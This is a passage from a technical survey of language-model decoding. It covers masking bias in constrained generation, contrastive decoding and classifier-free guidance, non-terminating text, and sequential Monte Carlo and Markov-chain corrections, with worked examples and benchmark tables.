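This guarantee is weak for long texts. At $p = 0.9$ and 512 tokens, the length limit in the paper's experiments, it allows a divergence of about 54 in natural logarithms. For top-k with $k = 100$ and a vocabulary of about 50,000, it allows about 3,200. Real models should stay well below the top-k figure, because their top 100 tokens usually hold far more of the probability than they would under a uniform distribution. For texts from Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, the measured product of the step constants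 varied less from text to text as $k$ increased.

### How often the model would break the rule

For hard constraints, the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to forbidden strings is more informative. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) call this probability $p_b$ in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*. They prove that for any value of $p_b$, there is a model and a set of allowed strings for which the masked distribution's divergence from the target is on the order of $\log\frac{1}{1-p_b}$.

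The proof uses two tokens and strings of length two. Suppose $p_b = 0.9$, so the model begins with the second token 90% of the time. It then nearly always writes a token that the rule forbids. Masking forces it to write the only allowed token instead, so 90% of the time it produces a string that the unmasked model would almost never write. The theorem shows only that a gap of this size can occur at each value of $p_b$, although Ye and colleagues conclude that the bias is universal across models and tasks.

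The same expression is also a ceiling, which follows from a formula in their appendix. Masking gives a valid string its probability under the model, $p(y)$, divided by step constants that are never above 1. The result $q(y)$ is thus never below $p(y)$. The whole-string target $\Phi(y)$ is $p(y)$ divided by $1-p_b$, so

$$q(y) \;\ge\; (1-p_b)\,\Phi(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{1-p_b}.$$

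If the model would follow the rule 95% of the time without a mask, the divergence is at most 0.05, and masking can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 5 percentage points. This is because in 95% of runs the model would never have drawn a token that the mask removes.

A longer text gives the model more chances to break the rule, so the upper bound on the divergence again depends on length. If the model has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden token at each step, the bound is about 5 for a text of 500 tokens.

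The ceiling limits how much masking can underweight strings that the target makes likely, but not how improbable the remaining 5% of outputs can be under the target. Some of those outputs may be strings that the model would almost never write.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) measure something closer to this second problem, the divergence of masked output from the unconstrained model. This is the average, over masked outputs, of the sum of $\log(1/Z_t)$. It equals the divergence from the whole-string target plus $\log\frac{1}{1-p_b}$, so when it is small, the gap must be small too. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* also uses it to bound the loss in quality. If each output gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for invalid outputs, the average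 score can fall by at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 could thus lower the average score by at most 10 percentage points.

The ceiling on $\mathrm{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,q)$ also holds for product ensembles whose exponents are positive and add up to one, with $Z$ in place of $1-p_b$, because their step constants can't exceed 1 either. The ceiling fails once an exponent is negative.

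### Dead ends and unfinished outputs

A correct mask allows only prefixes that have a valid completion, but the model may never finish writing one. Alpay and Senturk prove their guarantee only for masked outputs that reach the end-of-string token. A grammar for lists, for example, allows another item after every comma, so a model can follow it indefinitely. When the program reaches its length limit, the user gets an incomplete list, which is usually as useless as an invalid one.

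Masking can also force an unlikely continuation. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model recommends a product to someone who wants soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer" with probability 0.6, mostly because "soccer shoes" is likely, but the shop doesn't sell those. The only product in stock whose name starts with "soccer" is "soccer gloves", which has a probability of 0.06 before masking. "Used soccer shoes", which the shop does have, starts at 0.324. Masking raises the gloves to 0.6, because "gloves" is the only continuation allowed after "soccer", but raises the used shoes only to 0.36. The model then recommends the gloves more often than the used shoes, though they are less suitable.

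Some masks also conflict with the tokeniser. Grammars define text in units such as a quotation mark or a keyword, but one token can cover a closing quotation mark and the colon after it, or only half a keyword. A mask that handles one grammar unit at a time may forbid the combined token the model would normally use and force the model to spell the same text in unusual pieces. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can lower accuracy significantly. The output is valid either way, so checking only the format won't reveal the problem.

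### When constraints help or hurt in code generation

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on programming tasks. In the first experiment, six models wrote programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks types. A type checker examined each partial program and rejected any token that, under its rules, made a valid program impossible. Each program had a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests on HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, at a temperature of 0.1.

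| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 |

Every model did worse with the constraint, partly because some programs were left unfinished. Between 2.4% and 3.8% of the constrained programs ran out of tokens and 1.0% to 3.8% ran out of time, whereas unconstrained programs almost never did either. The drop showed no clear trend with model size. For Qwen2.5, which lost the most, the share of programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because the checker sometimes crashed.

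The checker was also too strict. It didn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that the program defines later. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

One task was to count even and odd palindromes. The unconstrained model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which is valid TypeScript. The constrained model had already written `is` when the checker blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. It then wrote a helper function that the program never called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution made the model loop until it reached the limit.

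This failure has two causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. First, the checker excludes good programs, and string-level sampling with the same checker would exclude them too. Second, masking keeps the opening `is` and has to use whatever name still fits, while string-level sampling would favor the accepted programs that are most probable under the model, such as those that define the palindrome test first. Because of the checker, some of the loss would probably remain even after a perfect correction for local normalisation.

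In a second experiment, the models wrote 100 configuration files in TOML, a simple format of keys and values, using a grammar that accepts every valid document. Biagiola and colleagues then made the grammar stricter by forbidding a space before the equals sign, though that space doesn't affect a document's meaning. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the share of documents that exactly matched the reference solution.

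| Model | Valid without a mask | Match, no mask | Match, complete grammar | Match, no space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.9 | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.8 | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 91.7 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal, because about 40% of its documents were otherwise invalid. With the grammar, it even overtook the 32-billion-parameter model. The largest model gained nothing, since it hardly ever made a syntax error. (Nearly all of its invalid documents had run out of time.)

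The spacing rule reduced the largest model's exact matches by 97%, and almost all of its documents hit the token or time limit. This may be because the model usually writes the space and the equals sign as one token. The rule would then remove that near-certain choice and leave only tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, including ones that make the key longer. The 32-billion-parameter model was barely affected, even though it is smaller. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested keys did not hurt any of the three models, presumably because these files seldom required either.

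### When the mask has little to do

Supporters of token-level scoring can reply that these are extreme cases, and that most users ask for output that a good model would produce anyway. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* argues on theoretical grounds that distortion is small when the model already gives valid continuations most of the probability. The ceiling above quantifies this, and it fits well with the 80-billion-parameter model scoring the same with and without the complete TOML grammar.

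Biagiola and colleagues also tested the reply more directly by training two models to write programs that the TypeScript checker accepts. The share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that passed the check rose from 72% to 92%. For Qwen2.5, the gap in correctness between unconstrained and constrained generation shrank from 10.0 to 4.4 points. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap almost disappeared, but mainly because the unconstrained model got worse.

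The likelihood measurements point the same way. At a temperature of 0.1, constrained programs had a significantly lower average log-probability per token on about 22% of tasks and no clear difference on 76%. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference vanished on problems that both methods solved. But that comparison excludes the runs in which the constraint harmed the output, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

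Özgü and colleagues estimated this gap for Mistral 7B, using 14 grammars for expressions that operate on fixed-length sequences of bits. The divergence of the masked distribution from the whole-string target ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, and it was below 0.12 for nine of the grammars. For four database queries, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. The same divergence is about 0.47 for the 17-string example, using natural logarithms. Most of these real grammars therefore distort the output much less than the toy example does, but a few come close and one exceeds it.

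These figures probably understate the problem. The team drew 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model for each grammar, kept the valid ones and compared the probabilities within that set. The set is unlikely to include a string that masking often produces but the unconstrained model almost never does. In the two-token example of Ye and colleagues, where masking produces such a string 90% of the time, this method would almost certainly find a gap of zero. It can show that masking keeps roughly the right proportions among outputs that the unconstrained model is likely to produce, but it can easily miss forced continuations like `isNaN`.

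## What happens when a model is subtracted

The upper bound on the gap for product ensembles depends on step constants that never exceed 1. Subtracting a model breaks this condition because it means dividing by that model's probabilities, and dividing by a small probability can make a score very large. DExperts, PREADD, proxy-tuning and classifier-free guidance all subtract, so the division's effect on both single tokens and whole texts matters.

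### A large model minus a small one

DExperts subtracts a model trained on unwanted text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a model that was merely small. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so text that a large model finds much more likely than a small one does should have fewer of these faults. The method looks for a text $y$ with a high value of

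$$\log p_{\text{large}}(y) - \log p_{\text{small}}(y).$$

DExperts also includes a base model in its formula. When one model's scores are subtracted from another's without a base model, the weights add up to zero, so the result depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, no matter how unlikely the text is under both.

Suppose a text begins "Marie Curie was born in" and only three tokens can come next. The probabilities are invented, and the last two columns rescale the ratios to sum to 1.

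| Next token | Large model | Small model | Large ÷ small | Without cutoff | With cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| Warsaw | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.82 |
| banana | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 1,000 | 0.996 | 0 |

The contrast correctly ranks Warsaw above Paris, but it gives "banana" the highest score by a clear margin, much as subtraction promoted "purple" in the DExperts example. Training hardly constrains probabilities this small, because a token that almost never occurs has little effect on a model's error. Li and colleagues found a real case in which the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast score of any token, although its probability was only 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one.

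The ratio also scores obvious tokens too low. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is almost zero and many wrong tokens score higher.

A plausibility cutoff prevents both errors. It keeps a token only if the large model gives it at least a set fraction $\alpha$ of the probability of the most likely token:

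$$p_{\text{large}}(v \mid y_{<t}) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\max_u\, p_{\text{large}}(u \mid y_{<t})$$

Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$. In the example, the threshold is 0.055, which removes "banana". After "unic", no other token can reach a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is the only candidate left and the contrast has no effect.

The original tests used GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, which are now old models, to continue news, Wikipedia articles and stories for 256 tokens. Human raters judged the contrastive text more coherent than top-p samples 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. Without the cutoff, the text lost its fluency and its topic, with perplexity rising from 18 to about 200,000 and a measure of similarity to the prompt falling from 0.69 to 0.23. The subtraction was also necessary. On a diversity scale where 1 means no repeated phrases, GPT-2 XL scored 0.04 on news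 when it always chose the most likely token and 0.92 with contrastive decoding.

### What later studies found

Researchers later applied the idea to models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image, perhaps because the training text often mentions them alongside objects that are. One remedy subtracts the same model's scores for a noisy copy of the image, on the theory that those scores depend more on learned associations than on what the image shows.

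*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes much of the reported improvement to the cutoff, which brings sampling close to always choosing the most likely token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on captions for 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph.

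| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noisy-image contrast with cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Most likely token at every step | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cutoff worked better without the subtraction. Replacing the subtracted scores with random numbers of similar size lowered LLaVA's figure from 57.2 to 51.4. The contrast also raised the scores of absent objects more often than it lowered them. A different contrast, which hides the most useful parts of the image, did better than the cutoff alone on LLaVA (51.8) but worse than choosing the most likely token.

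This is strong evidence against subtraction for captions, but it doesn't overturn the results for open-ended text, where choosing the most likely token was the worst method. A story has many more good continuations than a photograph has correct descriptions. More recent evidence suggests that mild subtraction reduces repetition. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a four-token repetition rate of 35.8% when it always chose the most likely token. Contrasting the model with its own weaker predictions, at a strength of 0.3, reduced this to 20.4%.

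### A formula with no distribution behind it

Contrastive decoding searches for a high score, which doesn't require the scores of all strings to have a finite total. Sampling from a string-level distribution does require this, and subtraction can make the total infinite.

Take the formula $p^2/q$, which classifier-free guidance uses at strength 2. Suppose two models can write only the word "ha", any number of times. Model $p$ stops with probability 1/2 at each step and model $q$ with probability 3/4. The string-level score of a text with $n$ words is

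$$\frac{p(y)^2}{q(y)} = \frac{\big[(1/2)^n \cdot 1/2\big]^2}{(1/4)^n \cdot 3/4} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The length cancels, so every text scores 1/3. Because there are infinitely many texts, the scores sum to infinity and can't be rescaled into probabilities. This happens even though both models are ordinary and usually stop after a word or two.

The token-level version has no visible problem. Continuing scores (1/2)² ÷ (1/4) = 1 and stopping scores (1/2)² ÷ (3/4) = 1/3, which rescale to probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The mean length, counting the end-of-string token, doubles from 2 under $p$ to 4. Each step constant is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and dividing by it reduces a text's probability by a quarter for every extra token. The total is finite only because of this reduction, which is not part of the formula $p^2/q$.

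The next table varies the strength $\lambda$ in the more general formula $p\,(p/q)^\lambda$, so $p^2/q$ is the row for 1.

| Strength λ | Mean length, token-level | Mean length, string-level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 4 | no distribution |
| 2 | 10 | no distribution |
| 3 | 28 | no distribution |

At the string level, each extra token multiplies the score by $2^{\lambda-1}$, so the total over all strings is finite only when $\lambda < 1$. In a token-level program, a user who raised $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 1.1 would notice only that the texts got slightly longer.

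A cap on length makes the total finite, but the cap largely determines the result. With a cap of 100 words and $\lambda = 1$, every length from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the average is 50 words. With a cap of 1,000, it is 500.

The total of $p^2/q$ can be infinite when the subtracted model $q$ makes long texts much less likely than $p$ does. If $q$ stopped with probability 1/4 instead, the total would be finite and both versions would shorten the text.

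Real models can cause the same problem even if they stop at similar rates. The total of $p^2/q$ equals the average of $p(y)/q(y)$ over texts sampled from $p$, and this ratio tends to grow with length when $p$ is the better model. Li and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of 0.59 per token between their large and small models on sampled text, a factor of about 1.8. If this rate held at every length, the total could be finite only if the text had at least a 45% chance of ending at each token. For texts that average 500 tokens and have a constant chance of ending, even a strength of 0.01 would make the total infinite. With a length cap and a strength of 1, nearly all the probability would go to texts close to the cap.

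This calculation is rough because Li and colleagues also adjusted the small model's temperature and context. The problem may be smaller when the same model is compared with and without a prompt. After several hundred words, the two contexts contain almost the same text, so the predictions may converge and the ratio may stop growing.

When a model is subtracted, there may be no correct distribution over strings, so token-level output can't simply be described as a poor approximation of one. Chan and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring a finite total in their definition, and their theorem about averages covers only positive weights. But computing the total is generally intractable, so a user may not know whether a given formula meets the requirement.

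The token-level view has a different problem. Local normalisation returns a distribution for almost any formula, so it is easy to assume that the formula also describes whole strings. Sanchez and colleagues made this assumption for text. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) make it in *Progress by Pieces* for image generators that work token by token, although they warn that a similar claim about diffusion models is generally incorrect. Their images have a fixed number of tokens, so the string-level distribution at least exists, whereas it may not for text of variable length.

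### Text that never ends

A token-level rule can also fail to produce finite texts. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) show in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that this depends on the probability that a text ends at each step if it has not ended already. The model finishes with certainty exactly when one of these probabilities is 1 or their sum is infinite. If the probability at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, it shrinks toward zero but the model still always finishes. If it is $1/(e^t+1)$, it shrinks too fast, and about 30% of texts go on forever.

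Du and colleagues prove that fixed-depth transformers, the networks behind most current language models, always finish generating text. Their scores stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so the chance of stopping never falls below some minimum. The same reasoning applies to a weighted sum of transformers' scores, even with negative weights, as long as no cutoff removes the end-of-string token. But the minimum can be very low. In the "ha" example, the chance of stopping falls from 1/2 to 1/28 at strength 3.

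In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove that a cutoff that drops some tokens at every step can make generation run forever, even with a model that always finishes when used alone, because the end-of-string token may be dropped each time. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia and always chose its most likely token. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the texts were still unfinished. Examples from other networks in the study repeated a phrase over and over.

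The plausibility cutoff has this weakness too. A model that is repeating itself often gives the next word a very high probability, so the end-of-string token can easily fall below the cutoff of a tenth of the top probability. Welleck and colleagues suggest always keeping that token as a candidate, but their guarantee assumes that it also keeps at least its original probability, which subtraction can reduce. In the "ha" example, stopping and continuing are equally likely under $p$, so the cutoff removes neither, and the text still doubles in length.

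*OneFlow* (2025) reports that stronger guidance consistently made image captions longer and more detailed in a model that writes by inserting tokens. At very high strengths, the captions described things that were not in the image. Guidance directly changes how often this model inserts tokens, so the effect may be larger than in models that write from left to right.

### How much strength is too much

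In recent experiments, the useful range of guidance strengths is often narrow. Some papers use 0 to mean no guidance and others use 1, so their values aren't directly comparable.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) tests guidance on models that pass text through the same layers several times. Guidance pushes the model away from a weaker reference state, and a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by 8 percentage points at a strength of 0.8 and by 20 points at 1.0.

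*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measures fluency in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens in any order. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5. On the sentiment task, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum. On most tasks, the text was also less likely to have the requested attribute at high weights.

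Collapse can also produce text with very little variety. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) counts both this and extreme perplexity as failures, and finds that guided models working with discrete tokens fail at guidance strengths of 10 or more. This may be because raising probabilities to large powers exaggerates whatever the model already favours. A model that applies guidance to continuous values stayed stable at strengths up to 100.

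Scoring whole strings wouldn't prevent most of this damage. The string-level formula multiplies the same ratios as the token-level one, so the score of a text containing "banana" is still multiplied by 1,000 raised to the power of the strength. Correcting for local normalisation would bring the output closer to the string-level target, but that target also boosts the wrong tokens.

### Limiting the subtraction

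Practical remedies therefore restrict which tokens subtraction applies to. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the plausibility cutoff to classifier-free guidance. The paper reports that this performs well, although it departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation. The union operator of Dekoninck and colleagues goes further by leaving unchanged the scores of tokens that the subtracted model doesn't favour.

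Other methods vary the strength from step to step. *SPREG* (2026) calls fixed-strength guidance indiscriminate and uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to intervene. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this idea. It applies guidance only when the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible, exceeds a threshold. The subtracted scores come from the same model with the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR" appended to its input.

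On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, guidance at every token lowered accuracy for four of the five models tested. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 72.9%, but rose to 84.6% when only the most uncertain 25.7% of tokens were guided. A separate test with Qwen3-8B supports the explanation that guidance does harm where the model is already confident. Guiding only the confident steps lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 71.7%, while guiding only the uncertain ones raised it to 78.3%.

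The size of the gain is less certain. The competition has only 30 problems, which each model attempted eight times, and 84.6% is the best result from five thresholds. The worst was 77.9%, below the unguided model. On other benchmarks, meaningless phrases such as "apple" also improved results over unguided generation, though less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model at uncertain moments, much as random numbers worked for captions. Guidance also clearly reduced repetition. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-7B often repeated itself when it always chose the most likely token, and selective guidance raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 51.5%.

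Selective guidance also saves time. Qwen3-14B took 2.7 times as long as usual to complete a set of benchmarks with guidance at every token, but about the usual time with guidance only where entropy exceeded 1.

None of these remedies specifically protects the decision to stop. In the "ha" example, model $p$ gives its two options equal probability, so its entropy is 0.69 in natural logarithms. A threshold of 0.5, which gave Qwen3-32B its best result, would apply the subtraction at every step and double the length as before, while a threshold of 1 would never apply it.

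## Methods for sampling closer to the string-level target, and their cost

When a string-level target exists, a program can sample closer to it without computing its normalising constant. Usually, the program generates text by token-level combination and then corrects for the step constants. This correction takes extra computation because the program typically has to generate several texts, or parts of them, to return one.

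### Rejection sampling and importance weights

A text's importance weight is its score under the wanted distribution divided by the probability that the sampler writes it. With a product as the target and token-level combination as the sampler, the models' probabilities cancel:

$$w(y) = \frac{\prod_k p_k(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_t Z_t$$

So the weight is the product of the constants that token-level combination divides by and then discards. In the two-model example, the first constant is 0.52 for every text. The second is 0.18 after *a* and 0.82 after *b*.

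| Text | Token-level probability | Weight | Probability × weight | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.346 | 0.52 × 0.18 = 0.094 | 0.0324 | 0.17 |
| ay | 0.346 | 0.52 × 0.18 = 0.094 | 0.0324 | 0.17 |
| bx | 0.304 | 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.426 | 0.1296 | 0.66 |
| by | 0.004 | 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.426 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |

The last column is the string-level distribution. The unlikely text *by* has the same weight as *bx* because the weight corrects only the sampler's error, which is the same for both.

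In rejection sampling, the program writes a text $y$, keeps it with probability equal to its weight $w(y)$, and otherwise starts again. The texts it keeps follow the string-level target exactly. In the example it keeps 19.6% of the texts it writes, which is $Z$, so each result takes about five attempts. No weight in the example exceeds 0.426, so dividing every weight by that number first would reduce this to 2.2 attempts, but for real models the largest weight is usually unknown. When the program subtracts a model's scores, weights can also exceed 1, and they then can't be used as probabilities unless they are divided by such an upper bound.

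Ye and colleagues apply this rule to hard constraints. Their program accepts a masked output with probability equal to the product of its step constants. On average, it accepts a share $1-p_b$ of outputs, where $p_b$ is the probability that the unconstrained model violates the constraint. Sampling from the unconstrained model and discarding invalid texts has the same acceptance rate, so the method takes as many attempts on average, but every attempt is valid. After $K$ rejections, the program generates $K$ more texts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, so the user always gets a valid text. If the unconstrained model violates the constraint 90% of the time and $K$ is 20, about 12% of requests reach this second step.

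Rejection sampling becomes impractical when valid texts are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write test scripts for a database program. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs followed the grammar, so one valid script would take about 250 attempts.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting complete texts wastes work on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights while the texts are still growing. For a product of models it works like this:

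1. The program starts $M$ partial texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. For each particle, it runs every model, multiplies their probabilities for each possible next token and adds up the products. The sum is the step constant $Z_t$.
3. It multiplies the particle's weight by $Z_t$, draws a token from the rescaled products and appends it.
4. It computes the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is $M$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight.
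5. If the effective sample size falls below a set share of $M$, the program resamples. It draws $M$ particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and gives each the average weight.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until every particle has ended, then returns one in proportion to its weight.

Suppose four particles in the example begin with *a*, *a*, *a* and *b*. At the second token, the three *a* particles each have a constant of 0.18, and the *b* particle has a constant of 0.82. The effective sample size is about 2.4. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of the number of particles, which is 3.6 here. Each new particle is then a copy of *b* with probability 0.82/1.36, or 60%, so *b* gets 2.4 copies on average. In a longer text, most of the remaining computation would then go to extending an opening after which the models give high probability to the same continuations.

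SMC therefore keeps token-level combination as its sampler. Chan and colleagues prove that this is the best choice when looking one step ahead, because the change in weight is the same whichever token the program draws. For the minimum and maximum, they apply the operation to the models' prefix probabilities instead of their next-token probabilities, so that the scores along a text multiply to the right total.

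With a hard constraint, finding $Z_t$ can be slow because the program has to check every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Benjamin Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of these checks. The program draws a token from the unmasked distribution and checks only that one. If the rule forbids the token, the program removes it and draws again. If the allowed tokens have 95% of the probability, the first draw passes 95% of the time. A few extra draws then give an unbiased estimate of $Z_t$, which is enough for an SMC weight.

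### What the guarantees cover

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the global normalising constant, whatever the number of particles. For simple importance sampling the proof is one line:

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\prod_k p_k(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_y \prod_k p_k(y) = Z$$

In the example, 69% of texts have a weight of 0.094 and 31% have a weight of 0.426, so the average weight is 0.196. The estimate remains unbiased with resampling, but the sampler must be able to produce every string that the target allows. A program that drops unlikely tokens before combining the models can't recover the strings this rules out.

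The returned texts have a weaker guarantee, because their distribution approaches the string-level target as the number of particles grows but is biased for any fixed number. In the example, a text drawn from the target begins with *a* 33% of the time. If a program generates complete texts and picks one at random in proportion to its weight, the result begins with *a* 69% of the time with one text, 56% with two and 37% with ten.

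Chan and colleagues cite a result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that importance sampling needs a number of samples exponential in the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target from the sampler. A divergence of 0.5, about the highest that Özgü and colleagues measured for masking, requires only a few samples. A divergence of 5 requires roughly 150, and a divergence of 50 requires too many to be practical. The divergence can grow with the length of the string, and the number of samples needed can grow with it. Resampling is meant to limit this growth by dropping poor openings early, but it can also drop openings that would have ended well.

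Researchers have to judge convergence indirectly. Chan and colleagues track the average of $\log\hat Z$, where $\hat Z$ is their estimate of the normalising constant $Z$. This average never exceeds the true $\log Z$ and rises as the approximation improves. In their tests, it levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles. This plateau suggests convergence, but it could also mean that extra particles rarely reach the strings still missing.

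Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, provide a stricter test. Given one exact sample from the target, they can compute an upper bound on $\log Z$ as well as a lower bound, and the gap between the two limits how far SMC's output can be from the target. An exact sample is sometimes easy to get. If the target is "texts to which a classifier would give this label", one can sample a text from the model and then draw a label for it from the classifier. The text is then an exact sample from the target for that label.

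None of these guarantees applies when the string-level total is infinite, as it can be under subtraction. In the "ha" example at strength 1, a text with $n$ words has weight $(4/3)^{n+1}$. Adding particles would never make the result converge, because a larger set tends to include longer texts, whose weights would dominate the result.

### Running times for ensembles

With $K$ models and $M$ particles, SMC needs $K \times M$ model runs at each position. A GPU can do many of these runs in parallel, so the time grows more slowly than the number of runs. Chan and colleagues timed an ensemble of one model under two prompts on a task that asks for data in JSON format. The figures are average seconds per answer.

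| Model | One prompt | Token-level ensemble | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 25 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles took a little over twice as long as ordinary token-level combination, a modest increase for ten times as many texts. It took 14 to 18 times as long as using a single prompt, but token-level combination already took six to eight times as long, even though it needs only two runs per token. Most of that overhead probably comes from the software, and a better implementation could reduce it.

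Sampling takes far longer when the models have different vocabularies. Chan and colleagues combine such models byte by byte, using the beam method of Vieira and colleagues to convert each one. With ten particles, this took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, at least 15 times as long as SMC over tokens. SMC over bytes needs a step for each byte, and at each step the program has to track up to 20 groups of tokenisations for every particle. Chan and colleagues suggest better batching or pruning to reduce the time.

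Resampling itself seems to matter little with ten particles. When Chan and colleagues varied the threshold from never resampling to resampling below 90%, average accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points for any task and model. They conclude that most of the benefit at this particle count comes from the weights. The outputs were short and structured, and resampling should matter more for long texts, where the weights can diverge over more tokens.

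### Markov chains over whole strings

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete text and repeatedly tries to replace it. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, the program proposes a new text $y'$ and decides whether to keep it or the current text $y$. If the proposals come from token-level combination and start from scratch each time, the probability of accepting the new text is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{w(y')}{w(y)}\right).$$

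The unknown constant $Z$ cancels in the ratio. In the two-model example, the program always replaces *ax* with *bx* when *bx* is proposed, but it replaces *bx* with *ax* 22% of the time when *ax* is proposed (0.094/0.426). After five texts, the current one begins with *a* 36% of the time. After ten, it does so 33% of the time, which matches the target. Picking one of ten texts by weight gave 37%, so the chain gets slightly closer to the target with ten texts in this example.

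Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use this method for grammars and generate the proposals by masking. Every proposal is valid, and they prove that the distance from the target shrinks with each step as long as the program sometimes starts from scratch. They compare three ways of proposing a new text. The first always starts from scratch. The other two keep the start of the current text and rewrite the rest. One of these chooses where to cut at random, and the other is more likely to cut where the model was uncertain.

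They tested these with Llama 3.1 8B on 36 problems that involve writing formulas or parsing sentences. After ten steps, starting again had reduced the estimated divergence by a factor of 5.1 compared with masking. Cutting at uncertain positions reduced it by a factor of 2.4, and cutting at random by 2.1. The team was surprised that starting again, the simplest proposal, did best, because it keeps nothing from earlier steps. One plausible explanation is that masking often introduces error at the start of the string. In the 17-string example, all of the error is in the first digit, which rewriting from a later position never changes.

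Open-ended text seems to need a longer chain. Gareev and colleagues used Metropolis-Hastings to sample from globally normalised top-k and top-p distributions, with proposals from ordinary top-k and top-p sampling. They drew 500 proposals for every text they kept, so 200 texts required 100,000 generations per setting. The proposals don't depend on the current text, so the generations can all run in parallel. A score for similarity to human writing changed sharply between 1 and 10 proposals and was stable after about 100.

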